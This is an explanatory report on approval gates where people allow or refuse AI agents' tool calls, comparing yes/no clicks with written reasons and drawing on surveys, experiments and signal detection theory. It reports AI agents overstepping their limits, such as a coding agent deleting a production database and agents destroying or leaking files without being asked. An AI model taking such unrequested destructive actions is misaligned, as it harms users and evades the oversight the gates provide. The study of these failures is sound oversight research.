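# Written reasons versus yes/no clicks when people approve the actions of AI agents

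## Approval gates for AI agents and the kinds of answer they ask for

An approval gate is a point at which an AI agent must stop until a person allows or refuses its next action. Most gates ask only for a yes/no confirmation, given with a single click or keystroke. People who answer many of these requests start to read them less carefully, which is usually called approval fatigue. One proposed remedy replaces the click with a written reason, in which the reviewer explains in free text why the action should or should not go ahead. This could make reviewers more careful, because it is hard to justify an action without looking at it, but they can also just type "ok". Telling whether written reasons help requires some knowledge of what happens at a gate, and a way to distinguish reviewers who judge better from those who have only become more reluctant to approve.

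### From tool call to log entry

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that uses a large language model together with non-AI software to call and run external tools. The model itself only produces text. A tool is a function that developers have connected to it, such as one that sends an email or queries a database, and a tool call is model output that names the function and fills in its arguments. Software around the model picks up the call, runs the function and returns the result as text, from which the model produces its next step. There is always a point after the model writes a call and before the software runs it, and the approval gate sits at that point.

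Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a company's database, and partway through the task the model produces a call to a tool named `execute_sql` with the argument `DROP TABLE orders_2023`. On the live database, that command would remove the table and every row in it. A similar case occurred in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) trace the incident to settings that let the agent write to production resources during a development task.

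Only some of an agent's actions should go to a person for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system in which deny rules block some actions, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and a person decides the rest. The sorting depends on whether an action can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. Dropping a database table, for example, is hard to undo and could do a lot of damage. Approval can also depend on where the agent is writing. On the scientific-workflow platform in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), coding agents can edit files in the user's own project directories without asking, but a write anywhere else in the home directory always brings up a prompt because it could change the agent's own permission settings.

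Suppose the call to drop the table matches a rule that requires approval. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a framework for building agents, works through a similar database deletion. The software pauses the run and saves the agent's state so that it can resume from there. It sends the application a description of the call, which the application turns into a permission prompt, a message that shows the proposed action and asks for a decision. If the reviewer approves, the tool runs with the arguments the model proposed. If the reviewer rejects the call, the tool does not run, and the model receives a rejection message that by default tells it not to retry unless the user asks. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a time limit for answering, after which the request goes to someone else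 or the system falls back to a safe default, typically blocking the action.

Approval prompts vary widely in how much they show the reviewer. Wang and colleagues found some that ask for permission with no context and others that preview every changed line of a file, but most production prompts show the raw command on a single line. A database administrator will know at once what `DROP TABLE orders_2023` does, but cannot tell from the command whether anyone still uses the table.

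The last step is the log entry, where AWS advises recording the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision, and any escalation to another reviewer.

### One gate, four kinds of answer

The prompt for the orders table could ask for its answer in several ways without changing anything else about the gate.

With a yes/no confirmation, the reviewer clicks "Approve" or "Reject". With retyping, the "Approve" button stays inactive until the reviewer types `orders_2023` into a field. This makes the reviewer look at one detail of the request and may alert someone who thought the agent was dropping a temporary table, but it doesn't require a justification. With a menu of reasons, the options might be "table no longer in use", "backup exists", "owner asked for removal" and "other". The reviewer has to commit to a claim, but the menu's designer has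 already thought of the claims, and a hurried person can pick the top one every time. With a written reason, the reviewer gets an empty box and has to come up with the justification as well as make the decision.

The difference shows most plainly in what the software keeps. An invented record for the yes/no version, built on the fields that AWS recommends, could look like this:

```json
{
  "reviewer": "m.okafor",
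  "notified_at": "2026-12-01T10:14:07Z",
  "answered_at": "2026-12-01T10:14:09Z",
  "tool": "execute_sql",
  "arguments": {"query": "DROP TABLE orders_2023"},
  "agent_reason": "Table appears unused; dropping it frees 40 GB.",
  "decision": "approve"
}
```

The version with a written reason adds one field, which software may label a "reasoning string" ("string" being the programmer's word for a piece of text):

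```json
{
  "reviewer": "m.okafor",
  "notified_at": "2026-12-01T10:14:07Z",
  "answered_at": "2026-12-01T10:15:02Z",
  "tool": "execute_sql",
  "arguments": {"query": "DROP TABLE orders_2023"},
  "agent_reason": "Table appears unused; dropping it frees 40 GB.",
  "decision": "approve",
  "reasoning_string": "No reads since the March migration. Last night's backup restores cleanly on staging."
}
```

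An investigator can learn from the first record who approved the deletion and that the approval took two seconds. The second record contains two claims that a colleague could check, but it does not establish that the reviewer checked them or that the reasoning came before the decision.

Both records also contain a reason written by the agent. Agents often explain their requests, and people easily confuse that explanation with the reviewer's own. Owen Lin's code change *add v2 command execution approval flow*, written for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, includes a sample exchange that shows how the confusion could arise. The request to create a file has a `reason` field, which says that the file is outside the agent's permitted workspace. The reply consists of the decision "accept" and a setting that limits it to this one occasion. Anyone who later searched such a log for reasons would find one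 for every request, even if the reviewer had written nothing.

AWS puts the agent's chain of reasoning in the background material that the reviewer receives before deciding, and the reviewer's rationale in the log of the approval application. The separation matters because the agent's explanation comes from the same model whose action is in question. If the model has wrongly concluded that nobody uses the orders table, its explanation will fluently repeat the error. The explanation can still help a reviewer who wants to know what to check, but it records no human judgement, and the reviewer can easily copy a sentence from it instead of writing their own rationale.

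### What current products accept as an answer

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, using public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material. They found that 15 of them had runtime approval, and they sort the available answers into five sets.

| Answers on offer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Allow or deny | ChatGPT Actions; Manus by default |
| Allow or deny, with an option to remember the choice for the session or permanently | Claude Code; Copilot CLI; Manus's "Always Allow" |
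| Approve, edit or reject | LangChain |
| Allow, warn, require a further step, or deny | Cursor's administrator settings |
| Approve with comments or modifications attached | Devin's plan reviews; Microsoft Agent Framework's checkpoint reviews |

The second set is the most common in production. None of the five makes approval conditional on a reason, and the documentation of individual products is consistent with this. In LangChain, an approval has only one field, its type, so the reviewer cannot include a reason. A rejection can include an optional message. To edit an action, the reviewer types corrected arguments for the tool rather than a reason.

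Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes closer. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a prompt to run a test suite offers "Yes", a "Yes" that also stops future prompts for commands of that form, a "Yes" that switches to automated review by a second AI model, and "No". On most prompts, the reviewer can press Tab on the plain "Yes" or "No" to open a comment field, which can be left empty. After a "Yes", Claude Code runs the action and then sends the comment to the model with the result, so the comment can guide what the agent does next, but nobody weighs it before the action runs. The options that grant standing permission don't take comments, even though they cover the most actions.

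Other products require less of the approver. OpenAI (2026), describing its own use of Codex, says that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, and that the logs can include these decisions. Its example rules for Codex include a "justification" line, such as a note that a command only reads data, but that text is part of a standing rule, not a user's answer to a prompt. Amazon's Bedrock Agents pass a function's name and parameters to the application for a yes or no. AWS advises developers to record the decision rationale in the application's own logs, although the checklist at the end of the same guidance omits it. Any organisation that builds its own approval screen can require a written reason.

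A setting for requiring approval does not always produce a prompt. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without prompting for approval, although the tool was set to "Needs approval". In ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser.

When these interfaces accept text, they mostly do so when a person refuses an action. This is useful for the agent because the person can tell it what to do instead. For oversight, written reasons matter more on approvals, because a harmful action goes ahead only when someone approves it.

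### Better judgement or just more refusals

Whether written reasons improve on clicks depends on two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful actions that reviewers refuse, so a "hit" means refusing a harmful action. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless actions that they refuse.

Neither rate means much alone. A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect hit rate and is useless. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, combines the two rates into separate measures of skill and readiness:

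d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard-normal units, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is discrimination, or how well the reviewer tells harmful actions from harmless ones. The second, c, is the criterion, which reflects the reviewer's general readiness to refuse. A higher c means less readiness, so the reviewer refuses fewer actions, both harmful and harmless.

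The formulas assume that each request arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who refuses whenever it passes a cutoff. Harmful requests arouse more suspicion on average, but the amount varies from request to request, and the bell curves for harmful and harmless requests overlap. If both curves have the same width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, and c is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. Then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, so z(H) − z(F) = d′ and z(H) + z(F) = −2c. Someone who answers without reading refuses harmful and harmless actions at the same rate, so their d′ is zero whether that rate is 5% or 95%.

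Suppose reviewers at a yes/no gate refuse 60% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones. Then z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51. The table compares this gate with two hypothetical redesigns on 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gate | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 8 | 98 |
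| Redesign A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 2 | 392 |
| Redesign B | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 4 | 98 |

Redesign A stops 18 of the 20 harmful actions, but its reviewers are no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. They have become readier to refuse, and now refuse four times as many harmless requests. That may be worthwhile where a single mistake would be ruinous, but a manager could try for the same shift without a text box by telling people to refuse when in doubt. The shift may also not last, since people whose agents keep stalling on harmless work have a strong incentive to loosen the rules or switch the gate off. Redesign B stops fewer harmful actions than A but more than the original gate, and it blocks no more harmless work than the original did, which indicates that its reviewers' judgement has improved.

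The distinction matters for written reasons because requiring a reason only for approval makes approving more work than refusing. That alone could make people refuse more often, even if their judgement doesn't improve. If a study reported only the hit rate, this effect would look like better judgement.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who relied on their own permission rules approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that reached them as prompts and refused the rest, a hit rate of about 33%. The hit rates for the same set of actions under the experiment's two other designs were about 60% and 54%. Part of the gap may come from the rules, which blocked 31 overreaching actions before anyone saw a prompt. But counting those 31 as refusals and the 15 that the rules let through as approvals raises the rate only to about 40%.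 These people may have been worse at spotting overreach or more willing to approve any prompt, and only the rate at which they refused harmless actions could show which.

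## How people answer yes/no prompts from AI agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence about yes/no confirmations from an experiment with paid testers and from figures on how customers answer real prompts. Anthropic published it in August 2026 to justify starting new Claude Code sessions on most plans with automated review instead of permission prompts.

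### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run anything harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but nobody had told them which behaviour the study measured.

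Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 that a tester had refused.

| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
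| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that got past automated review. A person clicking yes or no after the automated check would therefore have added very little in this study, though someone who saw only a few prompts a day might read them more closely.

It is hard to know how far the 13.6% applies to ordinary work. People usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command should stand out from a routine coding task, so the testers may have done better than ordinary users would. But the testers had no project of their own to lose, and a tester who saw a destructive command in an artificial environment could reasonably conclude that approving it would do no harm. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% of 107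 software practitioners said they were more likely to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment.

The testers' background is a little unclear. They are described as professional testers in Anthropic's text, but as "paid developers" in the chart caption quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). Willison, who blogs about AI tools, found the result easy to believe because he thinks confirmation fatigue is real. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in the content that agents read. The tester study calls for the same caution, since Anthropic makes the product that came out ahead.

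The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall rate. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts before it appeared may have clicked faster from the start. Choosing the timing at random would reduce this problem, but Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the command.

The fall in the share of dangerous commands refused, from 17% to 5%, does not show that testers got worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, because Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless ones. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early in a session. Their d′, which measures how well they distinguished the two kinds, would then be about 0.93. If they still refused 3% of harmless commands later, d′ would drop to about 0.24, close to random clicking. But if they refused only 0.5%, d′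 would still be about 0.93, and c, which measures reluctance to refuse, would have risen from about 1.42 to 2.11. Telling testers to refuse when in doubt might help only in the second case, although they let through 95% of dangerous commands in both.

### Experiments in which people refused more

Reviewers in two smaller experiments did much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the 34 people who decided every action individually had a hit rate of about 60% and approved 94% of the actions that their task required. Their answers varied a good deal with the request. Thirty of them let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

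*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request alone gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

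The volunteers saw one of four prompts. The first briefly described the action, and the second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

| Experiment and prompt | H | F | d′ | c |
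|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | not reported | – | – |
| Everyday actions in plain language | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.81 | 0.66 |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| With exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| With instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| With combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The values of d′ and c here are rough because they come from each group's pooled rates. Better information seems to have improved discrimination and made people more willing to refuse requests, including harmless ones. With only 20 people per prompt, Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that the last step, stating the combined effect, made no difference to unsafe approvals.

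These reviewers had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. Seven of 18 requests in the first experiment went beyond the task, and half of those in the second were unsafe, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command in a whole session of prompts. Rare targets are easier to miss. The experiments were also short, and supervising the agent was the participants' only job. Because these differences occurred together, the table cannot show how much each one matters. It is still evidence against the idea that people are incapable of judging an agent's requests.

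### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading the prompts, though people often cite it as proof. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and even a perfect reviewer would approve those. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions. One reviewer reads every prompt and refuses the 10 harmful actions along with 20 harmless ones. Another refuses 30 prompts at random. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the second reviewer approves an average of 9.7 of the 10 harmful actions.

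Anthropic compares the 3% refusal rate with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude Code presents them for approval. This suggests that users are quite willing to say no, but it doesn't show whether they neglect individual commands, because a plan can be wrong for reasons unrelated to danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding is much easier to spot in a plan than in one line of shell code.

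The settings people choose are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command. Another 43% have rules for programs such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and the 97% figure excludes anything that ran in those sessions.

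People who turn off approval prompts can still supervise the agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of an earlier Anthropic study, new users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That works for a bad plan or a clumsy edit, but it doesn't help if the user notices only after the agent has deleted a database.

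### Harm in flagged sessions and public reports

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety pipeline and came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible local change, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Anthropic found a gap between the two groups at every severity level it tested.

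Nobody assigned users to a mode, so this was not a randomised comparison. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work where a mistake does serious damage, so they will look worse even if the reviewing is just as good.

The percentages also depend on what the pipeline flags. If each mode produced 6 sessions with serious harm out of the same total, and the pipeline flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. The real numbers may be very different, but Anthropic does not give the totals needed to check. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but adds little independent support.

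Public complaints give a better idea of how approval fails in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and then checked its output. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated impact. Among the confirmed harms and attacks with a known outcome, 40% involved irreversible losses or leaks.

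Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, actions went through automatically, often because the user had turned on "YOLO mode", a setting that approves everything. In 31, including a few of the 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

In one example of an unhelpful prompt, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex then asked the user to approve a shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it did not, made the edit and searched the file for the result. The user could also agree never to be asked again about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Short commands can be just as opaque. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

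These counts come from bug reports, which people don't file when a prompt works, so they cannot show how often approval fails. The breakdown is still useful for judging written reasons. In the 80 automatic cases, requiring a different kind of answer would have made no difference, because the user had already chosen not to be asked. In the other 31, the user could have read the whole prompt and still not known what they were agreeing to.

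### How developers describe the slide into clicking

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed a larger group to see whether they recognised the same patterns. Several interviewees described a gradual loss of attention. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike, and said there were too many to go through them all. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time, and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. A third approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. One interviewee who still read and approved requests individually called it "exhausting".

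In the survey, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully. About a third said they skim, 20.6% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think that last figure is probably too low because it is self-reported. The tester study gives some reason to agree, although it involved different people in a different setting. Its refusal rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is hard to reconcile with 47.7% of people reading requests carefully.

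More than three-quarters of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it relies on people noticing that a request is unusual before they decide whether to read it, and someone clicking out of habit may not notice.

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers who carefully review the code agents write are not much more careful when approving agents' actions. Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer may read every changed line of code and still approve the agent's commands without reading them closely,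 and some of those commands leave no trace in the code.

Of developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both what they hear and how carefully they review. The survey cannot show what causes the association, but it makes warnings and awareness campaigns look unpromising, although one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had become more cautious after reading about such problems.

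Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed in a file) were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without looking closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but developers who inspect diffs may already be more careful.

### Whether agents push their overseers out

Anthropic responds to these problems by taking most routine decisions away from people. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) start from similar observations and blame how companies design and deploy agents. They sum up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". The person approving actions has to check them for safety while trying to get their own work done. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can follow, and current interfaces present them in a form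 that suits the agent's processing better than the reader's understanding. Because the agent now does most of the work, the person also gets less practice at the skills needed to judge it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that bad approvals could make later agents harder to oversee, though they do not show that this has happened. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals from users, which can include approvals. If a tired reviewer accepts a confident summary without checking it, and a developer counts the approval as success, training will favour more confident summaries that are easy to skim. In the tester study, counting approvals this way would mark 910 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands as acceptable. Salerno and colleagues similarly note that when a product learns a user's preferences from past decisions, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

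The evidence for the rest of Mitchell and colleagues' position is uneven. Anthropic's testers and the practitioners' accounts support the claim that people stop scrutinising frequent prompts. Testing the claim that using agents erodes a person's underlying skill requires studies that follow people over months, but here they rely largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI use.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The Claude Code figures suggest that users are already adapting, but that many do so by writing broad allow-rules and switching off the prompts.

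A second objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did catch more unsafe requests when the prompt explained more. But the median decision took 33 seconds with the most helpful prompt and 16 with the barest, so 100 prompts would take 55 minutes instead of 27. The volunteers also rated the most helpful prompt as considerably more demanding. People who already find the clicking tiresome are unlikely to welcome such a prompt on every command.

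Mitchell and colleagues propose changes ranging from planned breaks to grouping related actions for review. One proposal, which comes close to a written reason, is that at high-stakes moments the interface would ask the reviewer a question that can't be answered with a click, such as what assumption the approval rests on. They base this idea on research into how people make decisions with other kinds of AI, and do not test it on people approving an agent's actions.

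## Why repeated, mostly harmless prompts stop being read

Companies that build AI agents tend to explain approval fatigue as habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal that has no consequences. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both gave this explanation to a US government consultation. Researchers have measured habituation well, but people would also approve more requests if harmful ones were rare, if there were too many prompts to read, or if they trusted whatever the machine proposed, and a written reason can help with only some of these causes.

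### Habituation to a familiar prompt

The usual theory is that the brain compares each new sight with a model of what it has already seen. When the two match, the brain responds less strongly and the person relies on the remembered version. A reviewer could therefore recognise the look of a permission prompt and click "Approve" without taking in the command.

People can stop paying attention to repeated prompts very quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second viewing and kept falling after that.

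Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people over five days. Each day they lay in a brain scanner and rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times for three seconds. An eye tracker counted fixations, the points where the gaze comes to rest. The average count fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Overnight, participants regained about 0.37 of a fixation per warning, roughly half of what they had lost over the day's four viewings. The brain scans showed some recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no statistically reliable recovery on the fifth. To separate habituation from tiredness, the researchers mixed in pictures the participants had not seen before and used the response to them as a baseline.

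Nobody in the scanner had to act on a warning, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. They asked students to install and rank three Android apps every weekday from an app store built for the study. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app wanted. The students were told to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and they had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting. Among the 102 students analyzed, those whose permission screens always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. For those whose screens kept changing in appearance, the rate fell only from 87% to 76%.

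The students saw fewer than five permission screens a day, whereas Anthropic says developers using its product can face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. About 37% of the screens listed a forbidden permission, so a shortage of risky apps can't explain why the students stopped looking. The study assigned the changing screens at random, so the screens' appearance is the likely cause of the 21-point gap. The permissions on the fixed screens varied from app to app, much as the command varies in an agent's prompts, but that did not prevent the decline.

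Some of the decline probably has another cause. Students who installed a risky app suffered no harm, so they may have concluded that the rule did not matter much. That would help explain why rejections also fell among students with changing screens. Because Vance and colleagues analysed only the risky apps, their figures do not show whether students overlooked a forbidden permission or had become more willing to install any app. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is ambiguous in the same way.

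In the field experiment, a break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject a risky app. Few studies last long enough to detect such recovery. *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* (Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) examined 97 publications and listed the shortage of long-term research among the field's main gaps.

### Rare targets and the reluctance to refuse

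Even people who are trying hard miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, which means looking for one kind of object among others. Wolfe and colleagues first measured it by cutting the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%. People then missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a similar fourfold rise in a simulated baggage-screening task and notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

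Rarity seems to reduce people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to recognise one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, reluctance to report them (c) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while discrimination (d′) did not reliably change. Small studies tended to find the biggest shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the 1.8. In experiments described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers also gave up sooner when targets were rare, looking at fewer objects and answering "absent" faster.

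Caruso and colleagues found that people's reluctance shifted more when they learned after every answer whether they had been right. Someone who approves an agent's commands often gets roughly this kind of feedback, because when the command runs and nothing visibly breaks, the approval looks correct.

The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly, but only one raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy was short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also raised false alarms, which suggests that at least part of the gain came from people being more willing to say "target".

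For AI agents, there is only a rough comparison between common and rare threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. About 34% of the commands were threats. The average player missed a third of them, but players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the machine. Anthropic's testers, who saw one clearly dangerous command in a whole session, missed it 86% of the time. Unlike the testers, the players knew they were looking for threats, so rarity explains at most part of the gap. People can also review poorly when threats are common. Half the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, and volunteers with the shortest prompt still approved 55% of those.

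### When the best policy misses most harmful actions

A reviewer who weighed every cost correctly would also become reluctant to refuse when harm is rare. Signal detection theory gives the exact amount.

Let p be the share of requests that are harmful. Having read a request, the reviewer should refuse it if the expected cost of approving is higher than the expected cost of refusing. That is the case when the evidence in the request is more than β times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one, where

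β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a wrong approval)

The term in square brackets is the odds that a request picked at random is harmless. When harm is rare, these odds are high, so the reviewer needs strong evidence to refuse. If a wrong approval would do serious harm, the cost ratio is small and the reviewer needs less evidence.

To turn β into a cutoff, measure suspicion as a distance x from the midpoint between the two bell curves for harmful and harmless requests. If the curves have equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x is d′ × x. The best cutoff is the point where this equals ln β, so

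c = ln β / d′

Reviewers at the hypothetical yes/no gate refused 60% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, which gave a d′ of 1.53. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a wrong approval is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, then β is 999 × 0.01, or 9.99, its natural logarithm is 2.30, and the best c is 1.50. Since z(H) = d′/2 − c = −0.74, the hit rate is about 23%, and the false-alarm rate is about 1.2%. A reviewer with this d′ who uses the best c will therefore approve about 77% of the harmful actions.

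The table shows why, for 100,000 requests of which 100 are harmful. One unit of cost is one wrong refusal.

| Policy | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Refuse 60% of harmful and 10% of harmless | 40 | 9,990 | 13,990 |
| Best cutoff | 77 | about 1,160 | about 8,860 |

Reviewers who kept their old habits would do more damage than reviewers who approved everything, because they would stall nearly 10,000 pieces of harmless work to stop 60 harmful ones.

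So a low catch rate can be a sensible response to the queue, but this depends heavily on the assumptions. If a wrong approval is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the best policy refuses 78% of harmful actions and 22% of harmless ones. If a wrong approval is still 100 times as bad but one action in 50 is harmful, the best policy refuses 89% of harmful actions and 38% of harmless ones.

Skill at telling harmful actions from harmless ones matters just as much. With a d′ of 3, the best policy at the original odds and error penalties catches 77% of harmful actions and still refuses only 1.2% of harmless ones. Anyone who reads a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous should find it about that easy to tell apart from a harmless one. Rarity alone is therefore a poor explanation for the testers' 13.6%, and many of them probably either weren't reading or weren't worried about a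 test environment.

People also don't follow the formula closely. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, how often a target appeared influenced people's searching more than how much they earned for finding it. Reviewers who behave the same way will respond to the long run of harmless requests and give too little weight to how much harm a disaster would do.

### Alert overload in hospitals and at approval gates

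Hospitals have years of experience with software that interrupts skilled people too often. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the system may warn about an allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90%. It attributes these rates partly to false alarms, which can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also dismiss the alerts that could prevent harm.

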